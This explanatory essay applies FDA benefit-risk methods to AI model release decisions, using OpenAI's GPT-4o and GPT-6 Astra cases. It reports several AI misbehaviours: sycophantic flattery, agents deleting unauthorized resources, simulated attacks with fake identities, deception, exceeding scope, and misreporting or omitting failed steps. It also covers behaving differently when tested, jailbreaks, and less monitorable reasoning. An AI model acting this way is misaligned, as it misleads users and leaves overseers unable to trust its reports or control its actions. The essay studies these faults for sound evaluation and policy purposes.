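# Benefit-risk weighing in drug and device approval as a template for AI model release

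## What is decided when a medicine is approved or an AI model is released

Companies that run AI chat models replace them with new versions several times a year, and a new version can be better in one respect and worse in another. For example, an updated model might solve more mathematics and programming tasks than the current one but mislead or flatter its users more often. The company then has to decide whether to release it. Drug and device regulators have long experience with decisions of this kind. Any medicine can harm some of the people who take it, but regulators approve it when the evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its harms for the people meant to use it, given what is uncertain about both. This judgment, which regulators also make for devices, is called benefit-risk assessment.

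In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety and efficacy of drugs, biological products such as vaccines, and medical devices, according to the agency's *What We Do*. Congress gave the FDA differently worded legal standards for drugs and devices.

### What a drug's sponsor must show

U.S. federal law prohibits anyone from bringing a new drug into interstate commerce until the FDA has approved an application for it. The company that develops the drug and files the application is called the sponsor. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* defines the sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for marketing the drug, including responsibility for obeying the law.

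Sponsors do their own testing. They begin with laboratory and animal studies, then notify the FDA that they want to test the drug on people. Trials may start 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. After the trials, the sponsor submits a new drug application with full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, a description of how it is manufactured, and a proposed label. The sponsor must include all the relevant data it collected, even from trials with unfavorable results. The federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require the application's summary to close with a discussion of benefits and risks. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the FDA then review the sponsor's evidence, but they do not test the drug themselves, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*.

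The FDA approves a drug for a particular use. Each prescription label has a section headed "Indications and Usage", in which the sponsor must name the recognized disease or condition that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses. The example in the eCFR is penicillin for pneumonia. An indication is the condition and group of patients for which the FDA has approved a product. It matters because the agency judges a drug only "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labelling. A chemotherapy drug can therefore be a reasonable treatment for a lethal cancer even though it would be indefensible as a headache remedy.

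The standard for drugs has two parts, safety and effectiveness. From 1938, Congress required sponsors to supply evidence of safety only. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required them to show that the drug works for its intended use and that its established benefits outweigh its known risks.

To show that a drug works, the sponsor needs "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. In a typical controlled trial, the investigators compare patients on the drug with similar patients who get a placebo, a different dose, another treatment or nothing. They usually assign patients to the groups at random, and often conceal who is getting what. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026),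 an FDA draft guidance for sponsors, explains the reasons for these controls. Some patients recover by themselves, some feel better because they have taken a pill, and some investigators see improvement because they hope for it. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these influences from the drug's effect.

For a long time the FDA generally expected two such trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, the head of its biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every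 novel drug the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. He considers this a reason to worry about the strength of the evidence. How much evidence counts as substantial is therefore partly a policy choice, and anyone borrowing the medical standard for AI models has to specify which year's version they mean.

To be approved, a drug must be safe as well as effective. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, "safe" here does not mean harmless. In its guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA says that a sponsor demonstrates a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency calls this an "informed judgment", which takes into account the uncertainty about both benefits and risks, and what doctors or the agency can do to manage the risks. Congress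 has required the FDA to use a structured framework for this judgment but has not changed the criteria for approval.

The FDA applies this standard to the intended patients as a group. It may turn down a drug because the expected serious harms across that group are too frequent to be justified by a modest benefit, even though some patients who know the odds would gladly take it.

Doubt also counts against the sponsor. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse an application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, if the agency has too little information to tell, or if the proposed label is misleading in any particular. The FDA can later withdraw an approval if new evidence undermines it, and in an emergency the government can suspend one immediately. For a comparison with AI, the rule of refusing when in doubt probably matters as much as the weighing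 of benefits and risks, because the evidence about any new product is weak on some points.

### Devices

The legal standard for a medical device is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains that the agency determines whether a device meets this standard by weighing its probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. The word "probable" excludes benefits and risks that are only theoretical, so reviewers weigh those supported by scientific evidence. Reviewers also assess the device together with its instructions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the benefits must outweigh the risks when the device comes with adequate directions and warnings against unsafe use.

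The FDA accepts a wider range of evidence for devices than for drugs, including well-controlled trials, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market. Bench tests can carry more weight than trials. A clinical study of an implant may follow patients for only a short part of the implant's life, whereas engineers can load it until it breaks and simulate many years of wear. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count as evidence that a device is safe or effective, but FDA reviewers may consider them when judging whether its safety is questionable.

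How much a device's sponsor must prove depends on the risk, and the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* gives three main routes to market:

- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life, and the sponsor must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product.
- A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no legally marketed forerunner to serve as a basis for comparison.
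- A 510(k) notification is for a device of low to moderate risk that does have such a forerunner, called a predicate, and the sponsor must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

Most of the lowest-risk devices reach the market without prior review. Of the three routes, the 510(k) looks most like the release of a new model version, because the sponsor argues from a product already in use, called a predicate. That argument is only as good as the predicate. Since 1976 the FDA has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012.

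### What can get worse in a model update

A model update is a new version of an AI model that replaces or joins one already in use. Honesty and resistance to flattery are among the traits that can deteriorate in an update, and both terms need definitions.

Honesty is a model's tendency to say what its information supports and to report truthfully what it has done. If a programmer asks a model to repair some code and run the tests, and the model reports that they all passed without running them, it has been dishonest. If it ran the tests, misread an ambiguous result and said plainly that the result was ambiguous, it may be wrong but not dishonest. This distinction matters for measurement because a model can become more accurate overall while becoming less honest about its failures.

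Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. For example, a model might call a user's plan to put their savings into a business with no customers bold and visionary. Praise is a mild form, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists others from a version of GPT-4o that the company released and withdrew in April 2025: validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

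A regression is any behaviour that is worse in the new version than in the old one. If the old version admits in 95 of 100 test conversations that it cannot find a source for a claim, and the new version admits this in 88, that is a regression in honesty. If both versions had scored 60, there would be no regression but arguably a much bigger problem. A company that looks only for regressions would miss that problem, just as a 510(k) reviewer can miss a new device's faults when the predicate shares them.

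### How a company updates a chat model

The same OpenAI post describes, step by step, how the company updated the models in ChatGPT as of May 2025. Other companies' routines may differ, but the main stages are clear enough to compare with a drug application.

OpenAI's engineers start with a base model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, the training system rates the responses, and software adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes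 the resulting model. For example, a heavy weight on users' approval can make a pleasing but slightly wrong answer score higher than an accurate but unwelcome one, which would win if correctness were weighted heavily instead.

An update often combines many small changes to this training. OpenAI tests the changes separately, then merges them into a single candidate. The candidate needs its own tests because changes that are harmless alone may interact. The company had released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year.

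Staff next run offline tests, giving the candidate fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be, an assumption about users that cannot be checked with these tests. Experienced staff also talk with the candidate in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", which openly depend on taste and judgment. Under the FDA's rule for devices, an impression of this kind could raise doubts about a product's safety but could not establish that it is safe. Vibe checks should probably carry about the same weight in decisions to release a model.

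Safety tests are stricter, because a bad result on some of them stops the release until OpenAI has resolved it. In May 2025 these blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff also examined the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For the most advanced models, they checked whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and people inside and outside the company attacked the model to find its weak points. OpenAI was extending its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts), but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch. In the same post, it promised to let such faults block future launches.

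The last test before general release is an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with everyone else's. In design this resembles a randomized drug trial, with the old version as the standard treatment, but it measures whether people like the model. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, so a more sycophantic model may do better in such a test for that reason. The company would then be counting a harm as a benefit, as drug investigators would if they recorded a side effect as part of the cure.

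If the results satisfy the company, it releases the update to everyone and watches how people use it. It can also reverse the decision quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version when it withdrew the April 2025 update.

An AI company's managers and an FDA reviewer face a similar decision. Each has test results that point in different directions and has to judge whether the product is good enough overall for the people who will use it. But the reviewer doesn't work for the company seeking approval, and the law makes insufficient information a ground for refusal. The reviewer also has an indication that limits who the patients are and what the product is for, whereas people use a chat model for homework, contracts and advice about their marriages. Which parts of the regulators' method can a company use for a model update, and which depend on something that medicine has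 and AI lacks?

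## Release decisions on AI models that had become less honest

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made four release decisions that are useful test cases for the regulators' method. It released an update of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its launch, and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Each new version was better than the last in some respects and worse in others. All the models except GPT-6 Astra had become less honest or more sycophantic. GPT-6 Astra is included mainly because OpenAI judged the next two versions against it. OpenAI's competitors may decide differently.

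### GPT-4o, April 2025: released, then withdrawn

OpenAI wanted the update to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair. Its engineers combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a model that flattered its users and encouraged their worst impulses.

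One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

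Changes that are harmless one at a time can have this effect in combination, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could give a candid or a flattering answer. The candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the candid answer scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher once the primary signal's share falls below two thirds. Suppose three changes each take seven percentage points from that share. Any one of them leaves it at 73%, and the candid answer still scores higher. All three leave it at 59%, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

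Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test among its pre-release checks, although its Model Spec discourages sycophancy and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

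OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call". Under the FDA's rule on insufficient information, the same evidence would have pointed towards refusal, because OpenAI had a warning about the model's behaviour and no test that could confirm it or rule it out. High scores for mathematics or general usefulness could not replace such a test, and neither could users' approval, which sycophancy tends to raise.

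The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people.

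OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Afterwards it promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to run a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. Its most demanding promise was to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. If that rule had been in force in April, the testers' doubts might have been enough to stop the release.

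OpenAI's later system cards, the reports it publishes with its models on their abilities, tests and known faults, show signs of the promise. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published for GPT-5.2 that December, lists hallucinations and deception among the baseline safety evaluations. However, OpenAI did not stop learning from users' preferences. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names users' preference rates and measured correctness among the signals that train GPT-5's router, the component that chooses which model answers a question. A test for deception is also a weaker commitment than a rule that a bad result stops the launch. The clearest evidence that OpenAI would apply such a rule came in September 2026.

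### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also considered the model better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at doing only what the user had permitted.

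GPT-5.6 Sol had given OpenAI reason to care about this. In one case, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When it could not find them, it deleted work on three others without asking and shut down programs running there. It later admitted that some unsaved work might have been lost.

To compare the two models, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a 99.79% success rate in resisting prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or document.

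OpenAI disclosed one important regression in Astra, whose written reasoning had become less reliable for the people and software that monitor it. The company released the model anyway, pointing out that it was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. As a further protection, OpenAI began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools.

OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests, after concluding that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It then released the model gradually. A limited set of organizations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It had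 also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely as a programming agent. These tests extended to internal use the company's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided some outside support for this caution. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to details that Jackson (2026) quotes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

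Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes its attacks harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found them concerning because "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real". The institute's result does not contradict OpenAI's, because a model can misbehave less than its predecessor in everyday programming and more in a simulation that gives it an opening for an attack. But OpenAI's programming test was too narrow to support the company's general claim that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. The institute's report appeared more than three weeks after the release.

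### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: cancelled

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra as major. The benefit was therefore substantial and of a kind customers pay for.

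The Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken.

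These faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permissions but reports what it did, the user can often undo the damage. If it misreports work it was allowed to do, the harm is at least confined to that work. An agent with both faults may delete the wrong files and leave the user unaware that anything is missing.

Jain described the decision as a trade-off. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes her as saying that "you really do need to find what's the right line" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. Suppose an agent repairing a program lacks permission to open a file. A lazy agent gives up at once, although there may be a legitimate way round the problem, while an overzealous one finds a colleague's password and carries on. If engineers train the model to persist, the same tendency may lead it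 to finish more repairs and misuse more passwords. Blood thinners present the same difficulty, because the action that prevents clots also causes bleeding.

But this trade-off explains only one of the two faults. An agent may need to test the limits of its permissions to be persistent, but it does not need to conceal what it did. Users gain nothing from a false report, so that part of the harm has no obvious offsetting benefit. It should also be possible, in principle, to correct the reporting without making the model less persistent. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings that had stopped this one, so it seems to believe that it can repair the model's behaviour without starting again.

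The cancellation hurt OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer event, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

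The decision closely fits the promise of 2025, since deception was among the faults that OpenAI had said would block a launch. This time the company had test results as well as impressions. It may also have had other motives. Kobie places the cancellation amid a wave of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After those incidents, OpenAI had more to lose from another misbehaving agent than it would have had a year earlier. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will cancel a more capable model for being less honest, but weaker evidence that it would do so without such incidents.

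The company also had options between full release and cancellation, such as restricted access. Anthropic, for example, withheld Claude Mythos from the public and offered it only to approved organizations. Restricted access would have limited how many people GPT-6.1 Astra could mislead, but it would not have made the model's reports more truthful. Cancelling the new version did not remove all risk, because customers continued to use GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute made that model's simulated attacks public on the day of the announcement.

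The cancellation did not apply to every model numbered 6.1. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum's alignment tests include one of whether the model avoids deceptive interactions with users.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: released

Seven weeks after the cancellation, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. They were the most capable models for cybersecurity tasks that the company had released. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, one of the risk categories OpenAI tracks.

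The model's honesty had not fully recovered. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the system card, reports that both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those involving long agentic tasks. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might move a company's customer records to a new database, fail to transfer some of them, and report that the move is complete. The user then finds out when a customer's record is missing. OpenAI gives the problem its own page in the system card, under the heading "Blocker Deception".

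This is a regression against GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released to the public. The highlights don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could be more honest than the version OpenAI rejected and still less honest than the one it replaced. A company that compared a new model with a rejected candidate could report an improvement even if customers were getting a less honest model than before.

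The new models were also easier to jailbreak at first (to trick into giving help they should refuse). OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models turn down, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves with customers.

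Mowshowitz takes the steady alignment scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the tasks people give them to become harder. The card's highlights do not show whether this forecast is right. But it makes the phrase "performed similarly" less reassuring, since equal scores mean equally good behavior only if the test is equally good at revealing both models' faults.

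OpenAI released the models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, which concern misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model. They may catch an agent that attacks another company's computers, but they seem less suited to catching one that leaves a failed step out of an otherwise accurate report.

### How openly OpenAI explained its choices

OpenAI's fullest explanation of a release decision was for the GPT-4o update, and it came only after the decision had failed. The company said what had counted for and against the release, which side it had favored, and why that was a mistake. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed the regression alongside the improvements and gave a reason for going ahead, though its safety overview does not specify how large a regression would have changed the decision.

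The public learned of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra through a newspaper. Jain then named the trade-off and the kinds of behaviour that had got worse, but it is unclear from reports of her statements how large the decline was or where "the bar" was set. OpenAI was also open about the regression in GPT-6.2 Astra, but it did not argue in the card's highlights that the model's gains were worth it. The highlights mention the model's new abilities mainly as sources of risk, which leaves little basis for such an argument. Similarly, for GPT-6 Astra, the company put the benchmark scores in its launch announcement and the regression in its safety documents, so readers have to combine the two to compare the benefits with the harms.

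An outsider cannot tell from these statements why less truthful reporting helped to stop one model in September but did not stop another in November. The later decline may have been smaller. OpenAI may have cared more about GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions, which seems to have been weaker in GPT-6.2 Astra. Or the company may have found it harder to give up a second release.

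## How the FDA sets benefits against harms

When the FDA approves a drug despite its side effects, it publishes its reviewers' documents so anyone can look up the reasons. For new drugs, these documents include a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework, which summarizes what counted for and against the drug. FDA officials began developing the framework in 2009 because outsiders found it hard to follow the reasoning in long technical reviews, according to the FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013).

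### The table for drugs

The FDA's 2023 guidance on drugs describes a table with four rows. The top two describe the patients' situation without the new drug. Under "Analysis of Condition", reviewers record how serious the disease is, how it develops and which of its effects matter most to patients. Under "Current Treatment Options", they record how well existing treatments, including those other than drugs, work and which patients they don't help.

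The other two rows are about the drug itself. For "Benefit", reviewers consider the quality of the trials, the size of the effect, how long it lasts, and whether the trials measured something patients care about. They also look at how the effect varies between patients, since a few can improve a great deal even when the average improvement is modest. For "Risk and Risk Management", they consider how severe, frequent and reversible the adverse events are, how certain it is that the drug caused them, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them.

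Each row has two columns, "Evidence and Uncertainties" and "Conclusions and Reasons". Here is how reviewers might fill in the table for an invented drug that prevents migraines:

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Patients have migraines on eight or more days a month. | The condition is disabling but not fatal. |
| Current treatment options | Three approved drugs help about two thirds of patients. | The remaining third need another option. |
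| Benefit | Patients on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than patients on a placebo. No trial lasted more than a year. | The benefit is modest but matters to patients. It may not last. |
| Risk and risk management | Three of 2,000 patients had liver injuries, which healed when they stopped taking the drug. Blood tests gave early warning. | The risk is acceptable if patients have regular blood tests. |

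The reviewers then write an overall conclusion. In this case they might approve the drug only for patients the three existing drugs haven't helped. If the existing drugs worked for nearly everyone, they might reject the new drug on the same trial results.

In reaching an overall conclusion, reviewers also consider when the benefits and harms occur and which patients they affect. The harms may come within days and the benefits only after years, or the patients most likely to be harmed may also be the most likely to improve. It counts in a drug's favour if patients can tell early whether it is working. Someone who gets no relief from a painkiller can stop taking it and avoid further risk, but someone taking a drug to prevent strokes can't tell whether it is working. A less honest AI model resembles the stroke drug. If it leaves failed steps out of its reports, users may not notice that the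 work is bad, so they have no reason to stop using it.

*Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission* (Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff, 2026) describes the evidence column as holding scientific facts and the conclusions column as holding value-laden judgments. This separation helps because experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about the decision. The FDA gives the example of a new drug that works about as well as existing ones but has somewhat worse side effects. One expert might think another option worth having. Another might object unless the drug had helped patients for whom the existing drugs had failed. More data on the side effects would not necessarily settle this dispute, but separate columns make clear what the experts disagree about.

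For a model update, the top two rows would cover what people use the model for and how well the current version serves them. OpenAI's explanations of its four decisions were mostly about the new models' scores and faults, which belong in the bottom two rows. Without the top two, it is hard to judge whether an improvement meets a need users have.

### The factors and the worksheet for devices

Under the FDA's 2019 guidance for devices, reviewers assess a benefit by its type (such as longer life or less pain), its size, the probability that a patient will experience it, and its duration. They consider size and probability together, so a large benefit may justify a device's risks even if only a few patients get it, while a small one may have to reach many patients.

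FDA reviewers assess harms by their severity, number and rate, by the share of patients likely to suffer them, and by whether the damage is temporary, recurrent or permanent. They also count complications of the procedure, such as the risks of an anaesthetic needed to implant a device. They add up harms that occur together, since several minor ones can be substantial for a patient who has them all at once. GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping and misreporting are harms that can add up in this way.

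Reviewers then consider how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives exist and how patients weigh the benefits against the risks. Some patients would accept a very high risk for a small benefit, and others would not. The FDA regards the use of a device as inherently unreasonable if its probable risks outweigh its probable benefits for all reasonable patients.

The reviewers record all this on a worksheet of nine questions. The first four are whether there is any evidence of clinical benefit, how uncertain it is, whether the risks are more than minimal, and how uncertain those are. The fifth is whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Its only possible answers are "yes" and "unable to conclude", so a reviewer can recommend refusal without showing that the device does more harm than good.

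A reviewer who cannot reach a conclusion considers the question again with more factors, adding first patients' preferences and the available alternatives, then protective measures such as warnings or training for doctors, and then studies after approval. If the answer is still not "yes", the reviewer finally asks whether there is evidence of benefit for a modified use of the device. If there is, the reviewer starts again with that use. Otherwise, the reviewer recommends refusal.

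### A blood test that avoids 75 biopsies for each cancer it misses

One hypothetical example in the guidance is a blood test for women aged 40 or older whose mammogram has shown a suspicious lump or other abnormality. Radiologists have graded these mammograms category 4 on the BI-RADS scale, and doctors normally recommend a biopsy for that category, though most of the biopsies find no cancer. The test measures ten substances in the blood. Women with a positive result have a biopsy immediately, and those with a negative result wait a few months for further tests.

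In the sponsor's study, 400 women took the blood test and all of them also had a biopsy, which showed who had cancer:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive blood test | 97 | 75 | 172 |
| Negative blood test | 3 | 225 | 228 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

If doctors had followed the blood test, 228 women would have avoided an immediate biopsy. Of these women, 225 had no cancer and would have benefited. The other three had a cancer that the biopsy could detect, and they would have waited months for diagnosis and treatment. That is 75 unnecessary biopsies avoided for each cancer missed.

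The sponsor argues that this risk is acceptable by the standards doctors already use. Women in BI-RADS category 3, whose mammograms look less suspicious, usually wait instead of having a biopsy, although about 2% of them are expected to have cancer. Among the women with a negative blood test, 1.3% (3 of 228) had cancer.

The FDA does not accept this as sufficient, because the ratio of 75 to 1 counts biopsies and cancers without weighting them by how much each matters. A biopsy is unpleasant and can cause complications, but a late diagnosis can mean aggressive chemotherapy or death. To approve the test based on the ratio, reviewers would have to believe that avoiding 75 biopsies is worth more than finding one cancer promptly. The sponsor has submitted nothing to support that belief and did not study what patients would prefer. The FDA notes that women typically have a low tolerance for a delayed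 diagnosis of breast cancer.

The comparison with category 3 also has a weakness, because nobody knows whether a missed cancer in a woman with a category 4 mammogram is as harmful as one in category 3. If category 4 cancers tend to be more dangerous, the same percentage of missed cases would do more harm.

The small number of missed cancers adds to the doubt. The study's 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers detected runs from 91.5% to 99%. At the lower end, the test would miss eight or nine cancers in 100. The ratio would fall from 75 to about 26, and roughly 3.6% of the women with a negative result would have cancer, above the sponsor's limit of 2%.

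The reviewer answers "unable to conclude" four times on the completed worksheet. Follow-up visits for women with a negative result would reduce the harm, but neither the label nor training could inform doctors about what happens to women with a missed cancer, because nobody has the data. Studies after approval would come too late, given the harm a missed cancer can do. The worksheet ends with "Do not approve/grant", but it is marked as an interim assessment, and the FDA would probably consult a panel of outside advisers before a final decision.

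An AI company could calculate a similar ratio for an update, such as the number of additional tasks the model completes for each additional false report. Even a ratio of 75 to 1 would not settle whether to release the update, because a false report about a company's payroll could outweigh all 75 completed tasks, while one about a spelling correction would do almost no harm. The company would need to know what kinds of tasks the additional completions and false reports involved.

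### Rules for hard cases

The FDA tolerates less harm when patients have safer alternatives or when the users are healthy, as they may be with preventive medicines. In one real case from the device guidance, an implanted heart monitor reduced patients' time in hospital for heart failure by about three days. Implanting it required a two-day stay, so patients gained about one day and took on the risks of surgery. Similar devices gave about the same benefit without an operation, and the FDA refused approval.

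Alternatives also counted against a permanent birth-control implant. It prevented pregnancy over two years, and few women in the study had adverse events. But doctors sometimes had trouble placing it, and X-rays showed that it had broken in a few women, which laboratory and animal tests had not predicted. The FDA might have accepted these uncertainties for a device that met an urgent need, but it refused the implant because women already had safe and effective methods of contraception.

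The rule can lead to different decisions about the same drug, depending on the condition it treats. Montelukast treats both asthma and allergic rhinitis (which includes hay fever). Eggers and colleagues recount that in 2020 the FDA considered reports of psychiatric side effects, though it was uncertain whether the drug had caused them. Rhinitis is bothersome but less serious than asthma, and it has more treatments, so the FDA narrowed the drug's use for rhinitis. It also added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label.

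When patients have no good alternative, the FDA may approve a device with a very small and uncertain benefit, as long as the benefit still probably outweighs the risk. For example, it approved a device for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer because the side effects were less severe than those of the standard treatment, even though the device seemed to work only as well and even that was uncertain.

For model updates, this rule usually favours caution. Users already have the current version, and often a competitor's model too, so a company that holds back an update rarely leaves them with nothing. A programmer whose current model reliably fixes most faults has little reason to accept a new one that fixes slightly more but misreports some of them. The argument is weaker for tasks that no available model can do. The balance can also change even if the product doesn't. The FDA warns that a device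 it approved as the only treatment might not get the same assessment once better treatments are available.

The FDA judges a drug for the intended patients as a group, so it may refuse one that helps some patients and harms others unless there is a way to identify those who would benefit. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 50 improve greatly and 100 suffer serious bleeding. If nobody can tell in advance who will improve, the FDA would probably refuse the drug. If a genetic test picks out 200 patients, including all 50 who improve, and only 20 of the 200 suffer serious bleeding, the FDA might approve the drug for those 200. Their chance of a great improvement is one in four, compared with one in 20 for the whole group, while their risk of serious bleeding is still one in ten.

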